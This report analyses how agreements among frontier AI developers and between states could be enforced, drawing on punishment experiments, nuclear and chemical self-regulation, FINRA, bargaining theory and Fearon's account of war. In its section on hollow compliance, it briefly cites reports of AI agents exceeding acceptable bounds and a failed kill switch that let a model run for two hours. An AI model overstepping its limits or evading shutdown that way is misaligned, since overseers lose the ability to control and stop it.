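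People can become more willing to accept penalties. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose before every round whether to join a community with punishment or one without. About a third chose the community with punishment at first, but by the thirtieth round over 90 per cent did, having seen that its members earned more.

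### When penalties backfire

In some places, people punish those who cooperate. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, describes a version of the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. When punishment was allowed, players in Boston contributed an average of 18 of their 20 tokens, while those in Athens contributed fewer than 6. In Athens, Muscat and several other cities, many players spent money to punish people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Some were probably taking revenge for earlier punishment. Punishing cooperators was more common where people had less confidence in the rule of law and were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar cheating.

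Something similar could happen to honest AI developers by accident, if newspapers and politicians attack whichever company reports the most incidents.

A punished company can also retaliate. In Nikos Nikiforakis's *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), players could punish those who had punished them. About a quarter of punishments drew retaliation, people became less willing to punish, and contributions fell. Unreliable information can also make punishment less effective. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, 2010) found that players kept punishing when they had only inaccurate reports of what others had contributed, and often punished the wrong person. When the reports were very inaccurate, punishment no longer helped cooperation. A standards body with a single, careful procedure for deciding who is at fault could reduce both problems.

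Small fines can also encourage the behaviour they penalise. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated lateness as a service they could buy.

California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If breaking the rule gains a developer a month's lead worth $2 billion, as in the earlier example of an unknown danger line, a $1 million fine is too small to deter it. The European Union's AI Act allows fines closer to the right size. Developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide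 turnover, which is up to $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion.

### Ostrom's design principles

Elinor Ostrom also studied communities that had managed pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations. *Governing the Commons* (1990) lists eight features that the lasting ones shared. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Hay stocks were easy to see, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine.

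| Principle | Fit with a handful of frontier developers |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Partial: the leaders are known, but others can catch up |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Weak: methods change faster than rules |
| Users help to make the rules | Good for companies, though the public also bears the risk |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Partial: embedded evaluators work at some companies |
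| Penalties that rise with repeated or serious breaches | Good for late reports, poor for breaches that could be catastrophic |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Missing |
| Governments accept the users' right to organise | Uncertain under competition law |
| Several layers of organisation for large systems | Mostly missing above the level of the company |

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) and found that the evidence supported the principles well. Most of the communities studied were small, though, and a feature that successful communities share didn't necessarily make them succeed.

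The principles that depend on small numbers fit AI developers best. Five chief executives can meet in one room, and each can know whether the other four have signed. Penalties that rise with repeated offences are harder to apply to AI. A village can treat a first offence leniently because one extra cow doesn't ruin a pasture. If a single training run could cause a disaster, developers would have to reserve mild penalties for breaches that give early warning, such as a late incident report or a refused inspection, and stop the dangerous run.

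The herders Ostrom studied suffered themselves when they overused the pasture, and they expected their grandchildren to need it. AI developers have less reason to protect the people their systems could harm, most of whom have no part in any agreement.

### Chemicals and nuclear power

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Fearing strict regulation, the American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988. Members had to accept its principles and work towards more than 100 management practices, but they assessed their own progress without outside checks. Throughout the 1990s, the association didn't publicly expel any member for failing to comply.

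Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using US federal data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and after joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that without penalties, poor performers could use membership to share in the reputation of the good ones. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) compared members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members and estimated that the members' plants produced about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity.

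The same two economists found a better result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), members' plants had about three fewer accidents a year per 100 plants than comparable plants owned by non-members. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and is widely reported, while slow pollution mainly harms the neighbours. An AI standards body without penalties might therefore help companies stop their agents from damaging the companies' own systems, but do little about risks to others.

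The nuclear industry built a much stronger system of self-regulation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO worked. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against them all. Federal law also made every operator contribute if the damages from an accident at one plant exceeded that plant's own insurance.

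INPO increased the pressure on plant operators in stages. It first wrote standards for good operation. Every year or two, it sent a team of around 20 people, including experts on loan from other operators, to watch a plant at work for about two weeks. The team presented its findings to the plant's chief executive, and INPO rated the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5. The ratings were confidential so that staff could speak openly. But once a year INPO's president showed every company's rating to a meeting of all the chief executives, so an executive with a poor rating had to face the peers whose businesses his plant was endangering.

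Financial pressure reinforced the embarrassment of a poor rating from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The nuclear industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered the ratings when it set premiums. If a company still didn't improve, INPO could bypass the chief executive and go to the board. The final threat was that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant.

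Peer pressure from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had little effect on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania until the regulator made ignoring it very expensive. INPO had criticised the plant for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management was to blame, and the chairman and the president both left in 1988.

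Emergency shutdowns, a common measure of how well operators run a reactor, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was not the only cause of this decline. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators saved money by avoiding shutdowns.

The greatest difference from AI is competition. Most American electricity companies at the time had regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching one another. An AI developer that helps a rival improve its testing may also help it release a better model sooner. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that when Musk backed a slowdown in September, he proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models before release. INPO's visiting experts did something similar, but a visitor from a rival AI company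 would learn how far ahead the host was.

Oil companies, which do compete, have tried to copy INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar institute that would be independent of the industry's lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute. In 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside that same group.

### Why compliance can be hollow

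A company can have every committee and policy that a standards body asks for and still carry on as before. John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organisations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders expect them, and doing so brings in money and trust whether or not the structures improve the work. If the rules get in the way, managers keep them on paper and let staff work as they always have, a practice sociologists call decoupling.

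*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes how organisational practices spread through an industry. Governments and powerful customers demand them, professionals carry them from one employer to the next, and organisations that are unsure what works copy those that look successful. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell tested part of this idea on more than 2,700 American hospitals in *Customization or Conformity?* (1997). Hospitals that took up a popular quality programme early tended to tailor it to their needs, while late adopters more often copied the standard version, which gained them approval but did less for their efficiency.

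AI companies have similar reasons to copy one another. Nobody knows which safety policy works best, researchers move between the laboratories, and the White House accord prescribes the same offices for all six signatories. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has an internal team, an auditor and a board committee. To tell whether these matter, they would have to find out whether the committee has ever delayed a release and whether staff expected it to.

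Auditors can end up helping companies look compliant if those companies choose and pay them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a test of a remedy at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some plants were audited in the usual way. For the others, the researchers chose the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. An AI standards body could copy this by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors itself.

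Compliance can become hollow even when nobody is being cynical. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, although engineers knew that the rubber seals in its booster rockets were unreliable. Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights, starting in 1981. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the engineers and managers concluded that this much damage was acceptable, and the next decision started from the new standard. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. Managers wanted firm proof of danger, which the engineers didn't have, so the launch went ahead and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into its flight. Vaughan found that the managers had followed the rules, which no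 longer protected anyone because the organisation had gradually redefined what counted as a safe result.

AI developers are under similar pressure. Fladgate's round-up cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents exceeded acceptable bounds. The round-up also describes how, on 20 September, an automatic kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. If such incidents become routine and most do no harm, staff may come to see them as normal. Hashim and colleagues report that Mrinank Sharma, who once led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote to his former colleagues that people there spoke of "constantly sprinting".

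Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. A standards body could make use of these concerns by specifying in advance which events require a company to stop, and by letting staff report such events to someone outside their own management.

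### The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis called for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). They are modelling the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator of American stockbrokers.

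Reports conflict over whether the new body has started work, but as of early December 2026 it is safest to describe it as planned and not yet working. The best-sourced account, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (24 September), describes a plan to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, under the working title Standards Authority for Frontier AI. On 2 December, Ya Libnan listed the voluntary White House accord as the laboratories' joint step since Amodei's first essay and found "no real enforcement".

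The plan covers rules for incident reports, support for outside testing before release, certification of auditors and guidance on how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The founders had not decided whether the body would run tests itself or who could join. They did not expect the first round to cover Meta and many developers of open models, though the standards might later apply to models above some capability threshold. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that nobody had specified what enforcement powers the body would have.

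FINRA's power comes from the law, and the AI body would start with much less power. A firm that trades securities with the American public generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion puts the firm out of business. FINRA can also fine firms and ban individuals from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules and hears appeals. Even with these powers, FINRA and its predecessor supervised Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, one of the largest in history.

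| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | FINRA | Planned AI body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | Members themselves | INPO teams with experts from other operators | FINRA's own examiners | Outside testers and certified auditors, details undecided |
| Cost of a bad result | Almost none | Shame before peers, higher premiums, pressure from the board | Fines and bans | Undecided |
| Cost of leaving | Loss of trade association membership | Loss of insurance | Loss of the business | Undecided, perhaps none |
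| Regulator behind it | Not linked to the programme | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Securities and Exchange Commission | None in the current plan |

The laboratories first sought federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled. Stan attributes this to too little support within the administration, while 李 also mentions public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

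The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models is the government body best placed to support the plan, but it is weak. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent director in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It had also stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. The new Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

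The administration hasn't ruled out a stronger role. Scott Kupor, the force's vice chair, suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action, MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports. The force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the report is due by the beginning of February 2027.

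California may act sooner than the federal government. In November, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom proposed letting the state order emergency shutdowns, limit the use of AI to improve itself and place independent monitors in the laboratories. Hashim and colleagues report that his successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to start work on the proposals with the legislature in January. If they became law, a developer that ignored the standards body would risk intervention by a regulator that could shut down its model, which is roughly the position the owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant was in by 1987.

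Other companies could also apply pressure. Insurers could refuse to cover a developer that the body hadn't certified, just as the nuclear insurer required INPO membership. Large customers could require a certificate before buying, and cloud providers could require one before renting out computers for large training runs. Each of these would make it expensive to leave the body. But the biggest developers could probably do without insurance, and Google owns its data centres and designs its own chips.

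A body with the power to punish companies could punish the wrong ones. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while makers of many small custom models cannot. The chief executive of Cohere has accused the leading laboratories of forming a "cartel". If three companies write the rules and certify the auditors, they may be tempted to define safety as what they already do. FINRA limits this danger by giving more board seats to people from outside the industry than to people within it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in July that such design choices would determine whether a FINRA-style regulator works. It is still undecided who can join, who appoints the board and what happens to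 a company that fails an audit.

### Penalties between states

In September, more than 20 countries and the European Union called for binding government oversight of frontier models to replace corporate self-regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. But there is no world government to fine a country that refuses, so states that want to enforce an agreement have to use what they control, such as access to their markets.

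Members of the Montreal Protocol of 1987 agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They also agreed to ban trade in those chemicals, and later in some products containing them, with countries that hadn't joined. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer countries to trade these goods with, so staying out became less attractive. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett argues that the trade restrictions turned a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which each country wants to join if enough others do. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol.

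The main objection is that the ozone problem was unusually easy to solve. A few companies made most of the chemicals and soon had affordable substitutes, and the United States expected to gain from cutting its own use even if other countries did nothing. Poorer countries also received money to help them switch. Trade penalties may have done little more than bring in the last hesitant countries.

William Nordhaus proposed a more general version in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Club members would adopt a common minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, agreements without penalties achieved almost nothing. A tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region when the carbon price was $25 a tonne, but far fewer at $100, because paying the tariff was then cheaper than joining.

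The usual objection to Nordhaus's plan is that outsiders would retaliate. His model assumes that they accept the tariff without imposing their own, and he concedes that the plan would require changes to international trade law. An AI club faces a further difficulty because countries might have to give up a great deal to join. A country that exports goods worth $500 billion a year to club members would lose at most about $15 billion a year to a 3 per cent tariff. A government that expects advanced AI to decide the balance of power would readily pay that.

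Restricting advanced chips can put more pressure on a country than a general tariff, because very few companies can make them. But the United States already restricts their export to China, and a penalty that applies whatever a country does gives it no reason to change. To use the restrictions as an incentive, the United States would have to offer to relax them if China accepted limits that both sides could check. If the agreement later collapsed, China could use the extra chips in a race.

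Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang consider a much harsher penalty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals could start with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to cyberattacks on power supplies and finally bomb data centres. Knowing this should deter every state from bidding for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes relations between the great powers. They want governments to make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke each response, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

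The threat of sabotage deters a state only if the sabotage is very likely to succeed. Suppose a state values success at 100 and would lose 20 if a rival wrecked its project. It will go ahead unless it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above 83 per cent. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and retaliation would be devastating, but a state developing AI can hide a training run, spread it over several sites or copy the finished weights elsewhere before a rival acts. Progress that comes from better algorithms gives the rival even less to attack.

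The greatest danger is that a government will misjudge what a rival is doing. The line between an ordinary commercial project and a bid for dominance is vague, and intelligence agencies have misjudged rivals before, as they did with Soviet missiles. A government that waits for certainty may act too late, but one that acts on suspicion may bomb a data centre that was running a permitted model and start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

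## Bargaining over speed and over the gains

Before anyone can enforce an agreement, the parties have to settle its terms, and most terms favour someone. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's November proposal for shared capability limits did not specify where the first limit should be. Suppose the leading developer's best model scores 100 on some test and the follower's scores 90. Under a common limit of 105, the leader could lose its whole lead. If each developer may instead improve by 5 points a year, the leader keeps it. Both developers might prefer either rule to racing and still fail to agree on one.

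### The Nash bargaining solution

What each side can demand depends on what it would get without a deal. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the parties receive if bargaining fails, which for AI developers means the payoffs from racing. In *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), the mathematician John Nash asked what deal two people would reach if they were rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He required the deal to meet four conditions:

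- No other available deal is better for both.
- Parties in identical positions get equal payoffs.
- Ruling out deals they wouldn't have chosen anyway changes nothing.
- Measuring one party's payoffs in different units changes nothing.

Only one rule meets all four. If a deal gives the parties *x* and *y*, and disagreement gives them *d*₁ and *d*₂, they choose the deal that makes

(*x* − *d*₁)(*y* − *d*₂)

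as large as possible. This is the product of what each gains by agreeing.

Suppose an agreement is worth 100 to two developers together, while racing gives the leader 30 and the follower 10. Agreeing creates a total gain of 60 over racing. If they can divide the 100 freely, for instance by paying each other, the product of their gains is largest when each gains 30, which gives the leader 60 and the follower 40. That product is 900, compared with 800 if they split the 100 equally.

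Now suppose the leader keeps developing during the talks and its payoff from racing grows to 50.

| | Racing payoffs | Value of a deal | Gain from agreeing | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at the start | 30, 10 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Deal after the leader pulls ahead | 50, 10 | 100 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| The same, if delay destroys 15 | 50, 10 | 85 | 25 | 62.5 | 22.5 |

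The leader gains 10 by stalling. Delay may make the agreement less valuable, for example because both companies spend months running avoidable risks, but with these numbers the leader still gains as long as the loss is less than 20 of the original 100.

The follower could offer the leader 65 to sign at once. Both would do better than in the last row, but the follower has to believe that the leader will stick to those terms. As long as racing is worth less than 65 to the leader, its threat to walk out is a bluff. If the leader secretly keeps making progress until racing is worth 80 to it, the threat becomes real, and Nash's rule gives the leader 85 and the follower 15. A follower that foresees this may refuse to sign, or accept only terms that stop the leader's progress immediately and let someone check that it has stopped.

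A freeze on development during the talks would remove the reward for stalling. This is an argument for Lifland's proposal to pause first and negotiate afterwards, but also a reason a leader might resist it.

Nash's rule serves as a benchmark but predicts actual bargains poorly. Experimenters have found no consistent support for it or its main competitors, and people often settle on simple divisions such as equal shares. That habit could prevent a deal once racing is worth 50 to the leader, because an equal split would then leave the leader no better off than racing.

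### Why rational rivals may fail to agree

Political scientists face a similar puzzle about war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) points out that because fighting is costly, both sides should always prefer some settlement to war. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and state A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would cost each side 10. On average, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both would prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70. Fearon asks what could stop rational leaders from finding such a division.

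One obstacle is private information. If each state thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each demands at least 60 of the 100 at stake, and no division satisfies both. Talking may not correct their estimates, because each side gains by appearing stronger or more willing to fight. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about how good its forces were, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

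AI developers have the same incentive to exaggerate. In the example above, a leader whose racing payoff is really 30 gets 10 more if it convinces the follower that the figure is 50. The leader could prove its strength by revealing its unreleased model and training methods, but this would give away part of its lead. The American and Chinese governments have even less evidence of each other's strength, because satellites can't show what a data centre is running. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post that applies Fearon's theory to AI, favours more openness, but concedes that a government might become more willing to fight if it learned how far ahead its rival was.

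Fearon's second obstacle is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose an agreement is worth 100 in total, and either developer could get 60 by secretly breaking it first. Without enforcement, the agreement would have to give each developer at least 60, which is impossible with only 100 to divide. Both would still prefer a fair division of the 100 to an open race.

Shifts in power cause a subtler commitment problem. Suppose two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 a year, and each year counts for 0.9 of the year before, so the whole future is worth 10. A war would cost each state 1, and the winner would take everything. Each has an even chance of winning this year, but from next year A would win 80 per cent of the time. If B attacks now, it can expect 5 − 1 = 4. If it waits, A can give it at most all of this year's 1. From next year A will concede only what fighting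 would then be worth to B, which is 2 − 1 = 1, or 0.9 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9, so B attacks, even though a permanent equal division would have given each state 5. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears a later attack.

This applies closely to a government that expects its rival to build superintelligence first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates that a country that was alone in building it would have a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries could then no longer punish it for breaking earlier promises. That would give a government a rational motive for the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect, even if it did not doubt its rival's present intentions.

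Companies are better placed because a court can enforce a contract between them, provided competition law allows the contract. But a court can only enforce terms precise enough to test, and the leading developers have not yet agreed on how to measure capability.

A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon cites the European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory let others make matching gains. But a concession may itself be a source of power. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to Stalin in 1939 partly because it feared he would use them to press for more, and a war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid. Conceding advanced chips carries the same risk. Fearon's analysis suggests handing over such assets in amounts too small to shift the balance much. The United States could do this with chips, but not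 with the weights of a frontier model, which are useful only as a whole.

Fearon's third obstacle is a stake that the parties cannot divide, such as a throne. He finds this explanation less convincing because they could take turns, draw lots or compensate the loser. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. Two states could draw lots with the same odds of winning as in a war and avoid the destruction, but the loser might then fight anyway.

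Developers can share the profits from AGI and the influence over how people use it, even though it seems only one of them can be first to build it. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes a November statement in which OpenAI's leaders rejected the idea of a race with a "sole winner". If they are right, developers have gains to divide. Military dominance would be harder for the United States and China to share, because whichever country had it could take back the other's share.

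Fearon doubts that a handful of states would fail to coordinate in a stag hunt, since they could talk to each other. That may be too optimistic when each suspects the others are determined to race. Still, his argument is a reason to look for commitment problems before blaming a failed negotiation on poor communication.

### What psychologists find at the table

Fearon deliberately assumes that leaders are rational, but he also notes that he knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own military chances because an opponent stood firm, which fits the assumption badly. Psychologists have found several errors that can make people miss or reject a good deal.

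Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie's *Social Perception in Negotiation* (1990) found that most people start out assuming that the other side wants the opposite of what they want on every issue. Those who discovered early that this "fixed-pie" assumption was wrong earned more. Thompson and Dennis Hrebec reviewed 32 experiments in *Lose-Lose Agreements in Interdependent Decision Making* (1996). When both sides wanted the same outcome on an issue, they failed to notice about half the time, and about a fifth of the time they agreed on something else.

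AI developers could easily overlook interests they share and trades that would benefit each of them. They all want to protect their models' weights from theft, so they could agree on security standards while still disagreeing about speed. Each may also care more about some disputed points than the others do. A company that depends on sales to the public might accept a longer wait before using new models in its own research in return for a shorter delay before release.

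People also think less of an offer because a rival made it. Lee Ross's *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995) describes a survey of Americans about a plan for nuclear disarmament. About 90 per cent reacted favourably when they believed President Reagan had proposed it, compared with 80 per cent for neutral analysts and 44 per cent for Gorbachev. Maoz, Ward, Katz and Ross (2002) found that Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli peace proposal lower when the researchers presented it as Palestinian.

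Discounting a rival's proposal can be reasonable, because a rival's willingness to offer something is evidence that it benefits the rival. *Global Times* had some reason to distrust Amodei's plan, because it kept American export controls. But the participants in these studies judged identical texts, and a negotiator who discounts every rival proposal will reject some that would have helped.

A third error is to judge fairness in one's own favour. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of students the same papers from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, assigned them to opposite sides and asked them to settle. Students acting for the injured man predicted a larger award from the judge than their opponents did. When students knew their side before reading the papers, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent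 when they learned it afterwards. A leading developer may similarly think it fair to keep the lead it earned, while a follower thinks it fair to set equal limits for everyone.

Researchers have tested remedies for these errors, mostly on students. *Creating Convergence* (1997), a later experiment by Babcock and colleagues, found that asking people to list the weaknesses of their own case cut failures to settle from 35 to 4 per cent. *Unfixing the Fixed Pie* (2000), by De Dreu, Koole and Steinel, found that negotiators who expected to explain their decisions afterwards were more likely to abandon the fixed-pie assumption, and reached better deals. The disarmament survey suggests letting a neutral party make the proposals, a role that some researchers now give to AI systems. None of these remedies would remove a real commitment problem, but all are simple enough for developers to try before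 their first meeting.

### Changing what the parties compete for

The students who read the case before learning which side they were on were far more likely to settle. AI developers could likewise agree on how to divide the gains while each still thinks it might win or lose. Several proposals would arrange this or change the stakes in some other way.

| Scheme | Who has to agree | What could make it credible | Adopted? |
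|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Each company's board and probably its investors | A contract that courts can enforce | Not by any leading developer, as far as is known |
| Stake for a public-benefit foundation | The company and its investors | Ownership of shares, and state oversight | Yes, by OpenAI |
| Shares in each other | Both companies and their shareholders | Shares that have already changed hands | Only one way: Google owns part of Anthropic |
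| Side payments | The payer and the recipient, plus governments where chips are involved | Instalments that stop after a breach | Not between frontier developers, as far as is known |
| Promise to assist a rival | The company that steps aside and the one it helps | An outside judge of when the promise applies | By OpenAI in 2018, but missing from its 2026 principles |

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away a large part of its profits if they ever become enormous. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), defining "enormous" relative to world economic output. For example, a company might promise half of any annual profits above a threshold of 1 per cent of world output, which is roughly $1.2 trillion. No company's profits have come close to that threshold, so the promise would cost almost nothing today. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that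 it would be lawful under American corporate law.

Such a clause may not stop a race on its own. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this report, a developer gets 5 if it races while its rival holds back, and 3 if both hold back. Giving away half of everything above 3 lowers the 5 to 4, so the developer still does better by racing. The clause could do more by making developers less afraid of a rival's victory. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving the enmity between two teams that can see each other's capability lowers the risk of disaster from 42 to 23 per cent. But a company earning more than a trillion dollars a year would have plenty of money and influence to fight the contract.

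OpenAI's history shows how such promises can weaken as they become valuable. It originally capped Microsoft's profits at 100 times its first investment of $1 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. In late 2024, investors provided $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company without profit caps. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and its non-profit foundation now owns about a quarter of the shares.

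The state attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI's restructuring in return for 20 concessions. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions about safety and security. Another campaign, *OpenAI Report Card*, objects that nine of the foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board. Whatever the foundation does for the public, it gets richer if OpenAI beats its rivals, so its stake does little to reduce the pressure to race.

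Companies that own shares in each other have a more direct reason to hold back. The table below lists A's payoffs in the same prisoner's dilemma when each developer gets a share of the other's payoff.

| Share of the other company | Both hold back | A races alone | A holds back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
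| 30% | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Chicken |
| 50% | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Holding back is always better |

A small share swap has no effect, and a medium-sized one creates a game of chicken. Each developer prefers to hold back regardless of what the other does only if the swap exceeds 40 per cent. Swaps of that size would come close to a merger and work only if executives cared about the combined value of both companies. Google's stake in Anthropic has not made Google DeepMind's head sound less eager to reach the frontier first.

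Side payments can make a deal acceptable to both parties when it raises their total payoff but leaves one of them worse off. Suppose racing gives the leader 50 and the follower 10, while a slowdown gives them 45 and 55 because the follower can catch up. The leader refuses the slowdown, although it is worth 40 more in total. If the follower pays the leader 25, they reach the Nash bargaining solution of 70 and 30. The payment could be money, computing power or licences to useful technology.

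Governments made a comparable exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and states that had them promised to help with civilian nuclear technology and to negotiate on disarmament. Nearly every state joined, but the exchange was least attractive to the governments that most wanted the weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

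OpenAI's charter took the most radical approach, promising that the company would leave the race and assist a safety-conscious rival. It gave a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and left the rest to "case-by-case agreements". If a leader and a follower both kept such a promise, the last and most dangerous stretch of the race would disappear.

The wording left OpenAI to judge when the promise applied. It also postponed bargaining over the gains until OpenAI had the least leverage. If racing were by then worth 80 to the rival and 2 to OpenAI, Nash's rule would give OpenAI 11 out of 100. Investors would have had good reason to oppose stepping aside on those terms.

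No other leading developer is known to have made a matching promise, and OpenAI never acted on its own promise. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit the promise. The 2018 charter was still on the company's website in June. The new text is vaguer, saying that OpenAI expects periods in which it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, according to The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?*. That would cover a joint slowdown between equals, which the charter did not, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. A stronger promise would name an outside judge and set the helper's share of the gains in advance, while each company still thinks it could be the one that needs help.

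## AI systems as negotiators, mediators and experimental subjects

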